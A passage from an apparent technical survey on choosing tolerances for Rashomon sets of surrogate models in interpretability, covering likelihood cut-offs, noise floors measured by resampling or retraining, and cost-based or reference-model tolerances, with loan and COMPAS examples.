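The choice of reference mattered too. Comparing the models with the first one trained instead of the best raised the average from 56% to 81%, and the figure for ConvNeXt on abdominal CT from 12.2% to 67.3%. Part of this difference may be luck. If 50 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, so comparing the others with that model on the same images would exclude too many of them. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the reference on one sample and running the tests on another. Even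 then, a 5% test excludes about 5% of equally good models, or two or three out of 49, and one of those could be the only one that disagrees with the rest.

### Hacking intervals and likelihood cut-offs

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, by Coker and colleagues, defines a "hacking interval" as the range of results that honest researchers could report from the same data by making different reasonable choices. One version lists the permitted choices. In one example, a prediction is the average of the nearest data points, and predictions range from 0.57 to 0.70 when the researcher may use from three to seven points. The other version, called "tethered", permits any model whose loss is below a ceiling, so the interval is the range of a quantity over a Rashomon set.

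Under maximum likelihood, this is the profile likelihood interval mentioned earlier, so a confidence level can set the ceiling. For a 95% interval, Fisher and colleagues give a cut-off equivalent to letting the average negative log-likelihood exceed its minimum by 3.84/(2n), where 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The cut-off is about 0.00019 for 10,000 data points and 0.0000019 for 1,000,000. It shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the Hoeffding allowance, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so an error of about 1/√n in the weights raises the loss by only about 1/n.

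For least squares with a noise variance of σ², the cut-off in squared error is 3.84σ²/n. The network in the earlier example gives equal weight to income and savings. For a surrogate fitted to 500 applications with a typical error of 0.3, the cut-off is 3.84 × 0.09/500, or about 0.0007. The surrogate with equal weights had an excess loss of 0.00018 on the two samples described earlier, so the cut-off admits it and removes both false claims about which weight is larger. Over many samples, the cut-off would wrongly exclude this surrogate about 5% of the time.

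The network's outputs contain no noise, so this calculation treats the surrogate's errors as if they were noise. That is reasonable only if the errors are unrelated to the inputs and about equally large everywhere. If the surrogate is accurate for most applicants but badly wrong for the richest, the fitted weights can vary between samples much more than the formula implies. The Hoeffding bound requires neither condition, but it gives a far wider tolerance.

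### Sets that are valid at every tolerance

A guarantee that covers only one tolerance can fail if the analyst chooses the tolerance after seeing the results. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, construct sets that stay valid whatever tolerance the analyst chooses afterwards.

Their main case is a sequence of linear regressions in which each model adds one variable to the previous one. They admit a model if its risk (expected squared error) is at most a proportion ε above the lowest. Including a variable adds σ²/n to the risk, because the researcher has to estimate its coefficient from noisy data. Omitting it adds the strength of its signal, which is unknown.

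Cui and Yang build a confidence region for these signal strengths and compare each model with the ceiling at every point in the region. The inner set contains the models that meet the ceiling at every point, and the outer set contains those that meet it at one or more points. With a 95% region, the true Rashomon set contains the inner set and lies inside the outer set with at least 95% probability. This holds for all tolerances at once because they all use the same region.

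A simplified example has three variables, with risk measured in units of σ²/n. Within the region, the strength of the second variable lies between 4 and 9, and that of the third between 0.2 and 3. The three-variable model has a risk of 3. The two-variable model has a risk of 2 plus the strength of the third variable, so between 2.2 and 5. The one-variable model has a risk of at least 5.2.

| Tolerance | Inner set | Outer set | "The model uses the third variable" |
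|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | empty | two-variable and three-variable models | undecided |
| 50% | three-variable model | two-variable and three-variable models | undecided |
| 70% | two-variable and three-variable models | two-variable and three-variable models | not an invariant |

The outer set excludes the one-variable model at all three tolerances, so "the model uses the second variable" is an invariant at each of them, with 95% confidence. A claim that is false for some member of the inner set is not an invariant. If a claim is true for every member of the inner set but false for some member of the outer set, whether it is an invariant cannot be decided from the data.

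Many claims may be undecided. Cui and Yang show that when a variable's signal is weak, the uncertainty about its strength can remain as large as σ²/n, the same size as the error added by including the variable. If the candidates include every subset of the variables, these uncertainties add up, and the inner set can be very small and the outer set very large.

Their construction assumes Gaussian noise around a linear function of the variables, which does not describe a network's outputs. But a cruder version works for surrogates. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 surrogates and then measures each one's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 10,000 fresh inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured loss is within 0.023 of its true value. Adding 0.046 to any tolerance then gives an outer set, and subtracting 0.046 gives an inner set. Both sets cover only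 those 1,000 surrogates, so they cannot rule out a disagreeing surrogate that the analyst never collected.

### Changed data points and unmeasured variables

A dataset might have been different for reasons other than sampling, such as recording errors. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, work out what happens if K of the n points change. When the loss on each point is 0 or 1, this can change any model's average loss by at most K/n. At worst, a member's loss rises by K/n while the best loss falls by K/n, so widening the tolerance by 2K/n keeps every original member. The argument does not involve probability, so it holds even if someone chooses the changes to do the most damage.

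The same argument shows how many changes an invariant can withstand. With tree C as the reference, "the tree uses income" has a critical tolerance of 0.021. If the analyst measured the losses on 2,000 applications and uses a tolerance of 0.010, the claim is still an invariant after any ten applications change, because 0.010 + 20/2,000 = 0.020, which is below 0.021.

Hsu and colleagues also changed points in four real datasets and recomputed the sets with the wider tolerance. They report that more than 80% of the models remained when 6% of the data changed, and that the sets were nearly identical at 2%. By their theorem, all of the original models should remain in the widened set, so the 80% is presumably a measure of overlap that also counts newly admitted models. Protecting against a 6% change adds 0.12 to the tolerance, while Hsu and colleagues describe 1–3% as typical, and many true invariants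 may not survive such a large increase.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, widen the tolerance for sampling error and also for variables that nobody measured. Their method, UNIVERSE, starts from an absolute ceiling on the loss. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that raising the ceiling by

√( ln(C/δ) / 2n )

keeps every member of the true Rashomon set with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is any number at least as large as the number of members. Unlike the bound from Fisher and colleagues, this covers all claims about the set at once. The cost is modest because C appears inside a logarithm. With a million members, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.029. If the ceiling depends on a reference model, the analyst also has to allow for error in the reference's loss.

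Analysts rarely know how many members the true set has. They can use the size of the whole class for C, which is safe but may be wasteful, or estimate C from separate data, which is reliable only for large samples.

The theorem adds another allowance, equal to the largest complexity penalty any model in the class could receive. It does not shrink as the sample grows. Software for listing good trees requires a complexity penalty, which can push a good tree's loss over the ceiling. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, even a perfect tree with two leaves has a penalised loss of 0.02.

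If the outcome also depends on an unmeasured variable, each value of that variable may give a different true rule linking the measured variables to the outcome. UNIVERSE sets the ceiling high enough to admit all of these rules. This requires the analyst to supply an upper limit on the loss that any one of them would have on the whole dataset. The analyst also supplies a number, τ, for how much a variable's importance could differ between groups, and the method widens the final range of importance by that amount.

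Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on data with known answers. They split each of four datasets in half, fitted a small tree to each half using different features, and replaced the labels with the trees' predictions. The unmeasured variable was which half a row came from. They drew 100 samples at each of six sizes, from 100 to 500,000 rows. The adjusted Rashomon sets contained both trees at least 90% of the time, as intended. Because of the complexity penalty, the unadjusted sets often left out a tree that belonged, even with the largest samples. Since the labels were the outputs of known models, this test is closer to fitting surrogates than most experiments on Rashomon sets are. But the researchers gave the method the true values of the two numbers an analyst would have to guess.

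They then applied it to credit data from FICO. Every near-best small tree relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best tree had an error rate of 29%, and once the error ceiling reached 32%, the set could include a model that did not rely on the score. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score, which seems too strong. The result shows that an unmeasured variable of moderate strength could make the score unnecessary, but not that such a variable exists.

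Unmeasured variables can matter for surrogates even when the analyst can see all of the network's inputs, because a surrogate often uses fewer inputs than the network. The COMPAS surrogates described earlier used seven features while COMPAS itself uses 137, so two defendants could match on all seven and still have different scores. To make claims about how COMPAS uses those seven features, the analyst would need this kind of allowance.

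### When the network can answer unlimited queries

Statisticians developed most of these methods for noisy labels and limited data, but an analyst who can query the network at will usually faces neither problem. As the sample size n grows, all the allowances for sampling error shrink towards zero. If the tolerance consists only of these allowances, the set eventually contains only surrogates that tie exactly with the best one.

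The lack of noise speeds this up. Besides tending to enlarge Rashomon sets, a point that *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also makes, noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose each label is the network's output f plus noise e. On a single input, the difference in squared loss between a surrogate g and the reference r is

(f − g)² − (f − r)² + 2e(r − g).

The last term averages to zero but varies from input to input, which makes the true difference harder to measure. When the analyst uses the network's own outputs as the target, e is zero and the term disappears.

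Suppose the best linear surrogate for a loan network, over all applications, gives income a weight of 0.451 and savings a weight of 0.449. With the correlation of 0.9 used before, the claim that income has the larger weight has a critical tolerance of 0.002²/20, or 0.0000002. If the typical error is still 0.3, the likelihood cut-off falls below this tolerance after about 1.7 million queries, which is not many for a small network. The claim then becomes an invariant and, unlike accidental invariants in small samples, it is true of the best surrogate. Yet a surrogate with equal weights typically gives outputs within about 0.0004 of the best one's. Excluding it as unfaithful would be strange when the best surrogate is typically off by 0.3.

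More data removes accidents of sampling but does not solve this problem. Statistical tests are good at finding the best surrogate, but the cautious rule concerns surrogates that are nearly as good. A tolerance based only on sampling error also depends on how much computing the analyst can do, so someone who makes 10,000 queries and someone who makes 10 million could report different invariants for the same network and class of surrogates.

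One reply is that the supply of realistic inputs is limited even if a researcher can query the network without limit. Running the network on unrealistic inputs does not measure how faithful a surrogate is on real ones. A researcher with 156 breast ultrasound images cannot get a larger sample by running a network on them repeatedly. Fisher and colleagues faced a tighter limit in their COMPAS study, because COMPAS is proprietary and they had only its published scores for real defendants. In these cases n is the number of realistic inputs available, and the allowance for sampling error can remain large.

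The analyst could generate more inputs, but they would probably differ from real ones. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence of the real distribution from the new one is at most ε²/8, every model within ε/2 of the best on real inputs is within ε of the best on the new ones. The theorem requires the correct answer for each input to stay the same, which it does when the same network supplies the answers. But for an ε of 0.02, the divergence can be at most 0.00005, and it would be hard to show that generated scans or loan applications are that realistic. Generating more of them does not help, because the difference between the distributions stays the same.

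How well the reply works depends on the task. Researchers generate prompts for the indirect object task by filling templates with names and places, so they can produce as many as they like from the exact distribution they want to study. A network that computes exclusive-or on two binary inputs has only four possible input pairs, so an analyst who tests all four has no sampling error.

Even when realistic inputs are scarce, the scarcity is a property of the data, not the network. If a hospital collected 100 times as many scans, its allowance under the Hoeffding bound would fall to a tenth of its size, even though the network had not changed. It makes more sense to add the allowance to a tolerance chosen for another reason, such as how much circuit scores vary under bootstrapping or how large a difference in loss matters in practice.

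## Setting the tolerance from a measured noise floor

An analyst can also set the tolerance from the noise floor, which is how much a loss varies when nothing of interest has changed. To measure it, the analyst repeats part of the work, such as drawing the test inputs or fitting the surrogate, and records how much the loss differs between repeats. A surrogate then counts as equally faithful unless its loss exceeds the reference's by more than this difference. The formulas for sampling error cover only the choice of inputs, but repetition can also capture variation from random seeds, search procedures and hardware if the analyst lets them vary.

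### What to repeat

The analyst can choose the evaluation inputs again, refit the surrogate, or rerun or retrain the target network.

| What the analyst repeats | What stays fixed | Question the floor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the evaluation inputs | The surrogate and the network | Could the choice of inputs explain the gap between two surrogates? |
| Fitting the surrogate | The network | Could luck in the fitting explain the gap? |
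| Running the network | The network's parameters | How closely could any surrogate match outputs that vary between runs? |
| Training the network | The training recipe | Is the gap larger than the differences between networks trained this way? |

Measuring the noise floor by retraining shifts the question from what this network does to what networks trained this way do. Suppose a bank retrains its loan network with new random seeds, and each new network disagrees with the original on about 4% of applications. With a tolerance of 0.04, a retrained network would count as a faithful surrogate of the original. If only the original penalises applicants from one region, a surrogate that ignores region can probably stay within the tolerance, and the surrogates will then no longer all agree that region matters. That is reasonable if the bank wants to know what its training recipe tends to produce,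 but it doesn't help an applicant whom the original network rejected because of where she lives.

### Resampling the test prompts

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit found for one version of a task also works on another, such as sentences with three names instead of two. They found each circuit on 600 prompts, kept 5% of the network's edges, and tested it on 200 other prompts. The score was

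F(C) = 100 × (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the average margin of the correct answer over a wrong one, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is an empty circuit, in which every connection carries its value from an altered prompt. The whole network scores 100 points and the empty circuit scores 0.

They measured a noise floor for each version of a task as follows.

1. Take the circuit found for that version and its 200 test prompts.
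2. Draw 200 prompts from these with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and score the circuit on them.
3. Draw another 200 in the same way and score the same circuit again.
4. Record the absolute difference between the two scores.
5. Do this for 2,000 pairs of resamples and take the 95th percentile of the differences.

To test a transfer, Rai and colleagues ran another version's circuit on these test prompts and compared it with the version's own circuit. The transfer failed if the outside circuit fell short by more than the larger of the two versions' noise floors. This tolerance is additive, with the version's own circuit as the reference. Only one of the two floors describes the prompts in use, so taking the larger one makes the tolerance wider than the comparison needs.

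The median floor was 5.6 points, and the range was 1.3 to 21.9. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Some verdicts were close. In one of the seven pairs where neither transferred, a circuit fell 5.9 points short, just over the floor.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this floor is about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times the standard error of a single score. The median floor of 5.6 points therefore corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. Like the allowances for sampling error, the floor shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. With 20,000 prompts, the median floor would fall to about 0.6 points.

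One version, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall which object was in which of two coloured boxes, had a floor of about 122 points. The empty circuit scored almost as well as the whole network, so the denominator m(N) − m(∅) was close to zero. If the denominator is 5, a change of 0.05 in the circuit's margin moves the score by 1 point, but if it is 0.10, the same change moves the score by 50 points. The denominator also varies between resamples, which adds to the instability. Rai and colleagues excluded the only pair that involved this version, because no shortfall could have exceeded the floor. A tolerance of 122 points would admit the empty circuit. A floor this large makes the score unusable, so it is worth checking the denominator before computing the score.

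Their rule also needs a change before anyone uses it to set a tolerance on faithfulness, because it penalises only shortfalls. On lists of two objects, the circuit found for lists of eight scored 198 points and the circuit found for lists of two scored 111. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, although the eight-object circuit's margin above the empty circuit was almost twice the network's. Distance from 100 would be a better faithfulness loss, giving the two circuits losses of 98 and 11. The analyst can bootstrap this distance in the same five steps.

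### Refitting the surrogate

The circuit searches by Méloux and colleagues provide a suitable noise floor. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, rerunning the search on resampled inputs gave circuit errors with a standard deviation of 0.024. The errors from two runs would therefore differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.024, or 0.067, about 95% of the time. The best of their seven circuits had an error of 0.19, so a tolerance of 0.067 sets the ceiling at 0.257. This admits the five circuits with errors of 0.20 and excludes the one with an error of 0.41.

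Testing on more inputs does not remove a fitting floor. Fitting on more data removes it for a linear surrogate, because there is normally only one best fit. But a search that makes random choices can produce different surrogates on different runs, however much data it has.

A tolerance set from the fitting floor can count a circuit with an error of 0.25 as equally faithful to one with an error of 0.19, even when a large test set confirms the gap. The first circuit is less faithful, but if the analyst's method produces either one depending on the sample, a claim that holds only for the better circuit depends on which sample the analyst happened to draw. The fitting floor measures how good a surrogate the method can reliably find. That makes it a reasonable basis for a tolerance, but it depends on the method as well as the network.

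Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, judged changes in explanations against a suitable noise floor. Patel trained a random forest to predict incomes from census data, froze it, and then replaced people's ages with the midpoints of a few wide bins before passing them to the forest. Patel used LIME and a sampled version of SHAP to explain the same 120 predictions with and without this change. Because both methods use random draws, Patel also reran each one with new seeds on the unchanged ages to measure this floor.

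SHAP's figure for age moved more than it did between reruns under all six ways of binning, while LIME's did so under only two. In the other four, an analyst who ran LIME once before the change and once after would have had no grounds for attributing the difference to the binning. However, the floor was somewhat too high for this test, because Patel used different seeds for the reruns but the same seed before and after binning, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. A real change could therefore have stayed below the floor.

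### Rerunning the target network

Some networks return slightly different outputs for the same input, which is common with language models that companies host on their own servers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones such as GPT-4o. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one segment of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much the log-odds of the answer changed. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated r², the squared correlation between the two models' changes across about 27,500 segments. The median r² was 0.451.

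They compared this figure with a floor and a ceiling. To estimate the floor, they shuffled one model's changes among segments with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer, and the same pair of answers from the two models. The shuffled data gave a median r² of 0.175. Most of this came from deleting the question, which pushes both models away from their original answers. For sentences in the passage, the same shuffle gave a median of only 0.017, compared with the observed 0.404.

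This shuffled floor is the score a surrogate can get without information about what a particular segment contains, so it works like the random circuits used to detect trivial invariants. It does not measure variation between repeats. A tolerance that admitted an r² of 0.175 on all segments would be too loose to support claims about which sentences matter.

The ceiling comes from running each model five times. Write the measured change for a segment as A = S + E, where S is the part that repeats and E is noise that is independent from run to run. Two runs share S but not E, so their correlation is

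ρ = var(S) / (var(S) + var(E)).

Now let P be the prediction of a surrogate that has no noise of its own. The noise E adds to the variance of A but not to its covariance with P, so

corr(P, A) = corr(P, S) × √ρ.

Since corr(P, S) cannot exceed 1, r² cannot exceed ρ. If the surrogate is also noisy, then by the same argument r² cannot exceed the product of the two models' ρ values. GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.953 and GPT-4.1 had 0.958, so their ceiling was 0.913, the lowest of any pair. When Chlenski and colleagues divided each pair's r² by its ceiling, the median rose only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise between runs explains almost none of the disagreement.

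Noise matters more when the tolerance is strict. If the loss is 1 − r², even a perfect surrogate has a loss of about 0.047 against one run of GPT-4o, so an absolute limit of 0.03 would exclude every surrogate. An additive tolerance on squared error avoids this problem because noise adds the same amount, on average, to every surrogate's error. Noise makes a relative tolerance looser than its stated percentage. If noise contributes 0.047 and the best surrogate's true error is 0.100, its measured error is 0.147. A relative tolerance of 20% then allows a measured error of 0.176, which corresponds to a true error of 0.129, 29% above the best surrogate's.

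Rerun noise was small here for ranking surrogates. Each pair's r² had a standard deviation of at most 0.007 across the five repeats, so two single runs of the same pair would rarely differ by more than about 0.02.

Repeats made close together can miss slower changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five runs, so its rerun floor was zero. But those outputs had a correlation of only 0.925 with outputs from about two months earlier, because the hosted service had changed. An analyst who fitted a surrogate to the earlier outputs and tested it on the later ones would have been using two different targets.

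A floor based on a few repeats is also imprecise. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of visual counting, ran 18 combinations of model and condition three times each. Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the benchmark pools all 18 combinations. The pooled standard deviation is 0.70 percentage points, and the smallest gap the benchmark treats as real is 1.93 points. But the spread between repeats varied thirteenfold across the combinations. Some of that variation could be chance, but a single pooled floor is probably too wide for the steadiest models and too narrow for the most variable ones.

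### Retraining the target network

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked whether further training changes the inside of a language model by more than two runs of that training differ from each other. They summarised each network as a graph of the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together in two of its layers. They defined the distance between two graphs as 1 minus their overlap, measured in the same way as for circuits.

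They trained Qwen3-1.7B with three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

| Training method | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original network | Runs further from the original than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
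| Preference optimisation, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A researcher with only one fine-tuned network would attribute the whole distance of about 0.06 to fine-tuning, although two runs of the same fine-tuning differ by more than half that distance. The distance for supervised fine-tuning is still clearly above its noise floor. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues report only that they did not detect a change, because a distance within the noise floor does not rule out a change shared by all the runs.

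They also prove a limit on what a few reruns can establish. Suppose the original network differed from the reruns only as much as they differ from each other, so that it was just like one more run. Call a network the odd one out if it is further from every other network than any two of the others are from each other. Two networks, a and c, cannot both be the odd one out, because for any third network g, the distance from a to g would have to be both larger and smaller than the distance from c to g. With k reruns and the original, each of the k + 1 networks is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the original is at most 1/(k + 1).

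With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5 however large the gap is, even though the reruns provide six pairwise distances. Reaching 5% takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 for supervised fine-tuning, and all of them were outside the floor. The same limit applies to an analyst who refits a surrogate four times and uses only this ranking to test whether another surrogate differs from the refits by more than chance.

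Hardware also caused variation. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the same graphs on a different type of graphics processor, the graphs moved by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as when the seed changed. Their first comparison of preference optimisation mixed processor types. As training got longer, the number of runs outside the noise floor rose from none to two to all four, so the effect seemed to grow with training. On a single processor type, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

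I doubt that a retraining floor should be used directly as the tolerance for surrogates, even when the question is about the training recipe. A tolerance of 0.04 around the loan network admits surrogates that disagree with it on any 4% of applications, including disagreements that no retrained network shows. It would be more informative to find the invariants of each retrained network separately, with an ordinary tolerance, and keep those that hold for all of them.

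### Comparing many surrogates with a floor for two

A floor calculated from pairs of repeats is too low for a whole set of surrogates. If 20 equally faithful surrogates have measured losses with independent errors of the same size, the gap between the best and worst measured losses will exceed the pairwise 95% floor about 92% of the time. In those cases, an analyst who keeps only the surrogates within that floor of the best measured loss will exclude at least one that is just as faithful.

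The analyst can fix this by bootstrapping the whole set together. In each round, they resample the prompts, score every surrogate on the same resample, and record how much each loss changed from its original value. They then subtract the smallest change from the largest. The 95th percentile of this difference over 2,000 rounds is a noise floor for every comparison in the set at once.

With 20 surrogates and independent errors, the floor rises from 2.8 to 5.0 standard errors, which would raise the median from 5.6 points to about 10. The increase is usually smaller in practice because surrogates tend to have high losses on the same prompts, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation.

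### Noisy measurements and wide tolerances

Another objection is that careless testing loosens the tolerance. An analyst who tests on 50 prompts instead of 200 doubles the noise floor and so admits more surrogates.

Part of the reply is that extra noise leads the analyst to draw fewer conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because some analysts would prefer to avoid a conclusion. A bank that does not want to report that its network relies on race could test only a few dozen applications, get a wide noise floor, and truthfully report that faithful surrogates disagree about race.

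A better safeguard is a positive control, a difference that the measurement must detect before anyone trusts it. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on prompts from the training task instead of general text. These measurements were so noisy that only a shift in overlap of about 0.081 would have been detectable, roughly three times the shift that supervised fine-tuning had caused on general text. Fine-tuning did not produce a detectable shift on the task prompts, so they treated the whole comparison as uninformative.

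For surrogates, a random circuit of the same size can serve as the control. If it falls within the tolerance, the analyst should report that the measurements cannot identify faithful surrogates, not that faithful surrogates disagree. The empty circuit is an even easier test to pass, and a tolerance set from the 122-point floor would have failed it. These controls catch only the worst cases. A moderately noisy pipeline can exclude random circuits and still admit mediocre surrogates, so readers also need to know the noise floor and how many prompts were used to measure it.

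### Equal losses and different explanations

Even a well-measured noise floor for the loss does not measure how much explanations vary. In Patel's experiment, LIME's local fit stayed almost constant across the binning conditions while its figures for age changed. When two equally faithful surrogates give different explanations, we cannot tell from the loss floor whether they differ more than two refits would.

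The remedy is to measure a second noise floor on the explanations themselves. Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the prompts for the same version of a task. The circuits overlapped by 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of edges. An overlap of 0.55 between circuits for two different versions is therefore little evidence that the network handles them differently. Where neither circuit transferred, the overlaps were lower, from 0.30 to 0.48. The true floor may be a little higher than 0.58, because circuits found on half the prompts are probably noisier than those found on all of them.

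For some explanations, a formula gives the second floor. Researchers often represent a concept inside a network as a direction, by subtracting the average activations on one group of prompts from the average on another. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) calculates how well two such directions agree when they come from separate halves of the same data. Their expected cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is approximately

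1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²)),

where d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is now the distance between the groups' true averages divided by the noise in one dimension. With 1,000 prompts per group, 4,000 dimensions and a ρ of 10, the two halves agree at only about 0.86. If directions from two different surrogates also agree at 0.86, their disagreement is no larger than the noise.

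An analyst can use an explanation floor to tell whether a surrogate that violates a claim offers a rival explanation or differs only in an unstable detail. The claim still fails if any admitted surrogate violates it, but knowing the reason can suggest a better claim. In the earlier example of a network that gives equal weight to income and savings, the gap between the fitted weights has a standard deviation of 0.06, so gaps from two refits can easily differ by up to 0.17. The two samples there gave gaps of 0.06 in opposite directions, a difference of only 0.12, so the analyst has no reason to treat the fits as competing accounts of the network. A better claim is that the two weights are within 0.1 of each other, which is true of both fits and of the network.

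## Setting the tolerance from the cost of error, a reference model or the shape of the curve

Noise determines how small a difference in faithfulness an analyst can detect, but not how large a difference must be to matter. Analysts have therefore also based the tolerance on the consequences of errors, the loss of a model already in use, the number of conclusions that remain, or convention.

### The cost of error

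Under a cost rule, the analyst admits every surrogate whose errors are too small to matter for the intended use. Suppose a bank uses a small tree to tell applicants why its loan network accepted or rejected them. Whenever the tree and the network disagree, the explanation describes a decision the network did not make. If the bank can handle three such cases in every hundred by hand, any tree with a loss of at most 0.030 is good enough.

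This gives an absolute ceiling on loss, because the cost depends on all of a surrogate's errors, not on how far it falls short of the best one. If the most faithful tree had a loss of 0.08, no tree would meet the ceiling, and the bank would learn that trees of this size are not faithful enough for its purpose.

People often know how much error they can accept. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, point out that a lender may struggle to say what gap in credit scores between groups is acceptable, but can easily name an acceptable default rate among the loans it approves. An acceptable error is harder to choose when the surrogate serves only as an explanation. Nobody acts on the outputs of a circuit, so an extra disagreement with the network does no harm by itself. The harm comes from believing something false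 about the network, and the loss does not measure that harm.

An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If 3% of applicants come from one region, a tree with a loss of 0.030 could be wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. The bank can prevent this by setting a separate ceiling for each region.

### Expressing a loss as training compute

It can be hard to tell how much an increase in loss matters. Researchers usually score a language model by its cross-entropy on the next token (a word or part of a word), and few people could say whether a rise of 0.1 is important. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a way to interpret such a rise. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from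 those features. To test one, Gao and colleagues replaced the original activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. This patched model is a surrogate for the original.

Earlier work had compared the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the formula

loss recovered = (H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the original model's loss, H\* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues objected that zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well.

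"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures the error by how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the patched one. This amount is read from a curve of loss against training compute, then divided by the compute used to train the original model. For an autoencoder with 16 million features in GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

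Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, later used the same idea under the name "Pretraining Compute Recovered". They split the weights of a small language model into simple parts, aiming for each input to need only a few of them. On their scale, the original model's loss of 2.71 counts as 100% and a loss of 2.84 as 26.9%. On the older loss recovered scale, the same rise would still give 98.4% if zeroing the activations left the model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which would make H₀ 10.8. The older scale is still used, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

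The conversion can turn a share of compute into a tolerance. If the loss changes linearly with the logarithm of compute, each halving of compute between the two points from Bushnaq and colleagues adds about 0.07 to the loss. To admit every surrogate worth at least 90% of the original compute, the additive tolerance must then be about 0.01. For a larger model that loses only 0.02 with each halving, the same rule gives about 0.003, so a fixed tolerance of 0.01 would be much more lenient for the larger model.

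However, cross-entropy measures accuracy, not faithfulness, so a patched model that scores 90% could still make rather different predictions from the original. The conversion also changes only the units, so somebody still has to decide whether 90% of the compute is enough.

### Accepting whatever is as good as the model in use

If the bank already explains its decisions with tree C, it has accepted a loss of 0.024. Trees A and B are more faithful, so the bank has no grounds for rejecting them as unfaithful. With tree C as the reference and a tolerance of zero, the set contains A, B and C, which all use income. The bank doesn't have to choose a number, and anyone who trusts tree C has to take disagreement from A or B seriously.

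Coston and colleagues applied this rule to COMPAS, using data on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, half of them for training. They considered models that predict reoffending from a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and kept those whose training loss was at most 1% above that of COMPAS. Within this set, they searched for the smallest and largest differences in average score between groups. The models predict whether defendants reoffended, not how COMPAS scored them, so COMPAS is only a reference and the models are not surrogates for it.

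| Difference in average score on the test data | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white, all defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Black minus white, those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Black minus white, those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| Under 25 minus older, all defendants | −0.296 | 0.433 | 0.173 |

COMPAS has a larger racial gap than any model in the set on all three measures. Coston and colleagues connect this to the legal test of "business necessity", which requires an organisation to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group. The justification is weak if another model performs as well as the tool in use with a smaller gap, so that tool is the right reference for this question.

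COMPAS is a poor reference for finding out what good models agree on. The model with the largest racial gap across all defendants had a test loss of 0.067, compared with 0.102 for COMPAS. A ceiling 1% above COMPAS is therefore at least 54% above the best model in the class, if we apply it to the test losses. This is so loose that some admitted models give defendants under 25 much lower scores than older ones, while others give them much higher scores (last row of the table). The surrogates that Laberge and colleagues admitted at 2% above the best loss all agreed on the direction of age's effect, though they imitated COMPAS scores and compared only two defendants.

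Coston and colleagues also plotted the range of racial gaps on the training data at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%. A larger tolerance admits every model that a smaller one does, so the range can't narrow as the tolerance grows. Going from 1% to 10% raises the maximum allowed loss from about 54% to about 67% above 0.067. Using COMPAS rather than the best model as the reference therefore loosens the limit far more than raising the tolerance from 1% to 10% does.

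### A 10% tolerance for surrogates of COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues studied surrogates that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from a defendant's age, number of prior offences, type of charge, race and sex. They used 500 of their 3,373 defendants to choose the class of surrogates, fit the reference model and set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated squared error. They used the other 2,873 to measure reliance on a group of variables, which is the loss after scrambling those variables divided by the loss before.

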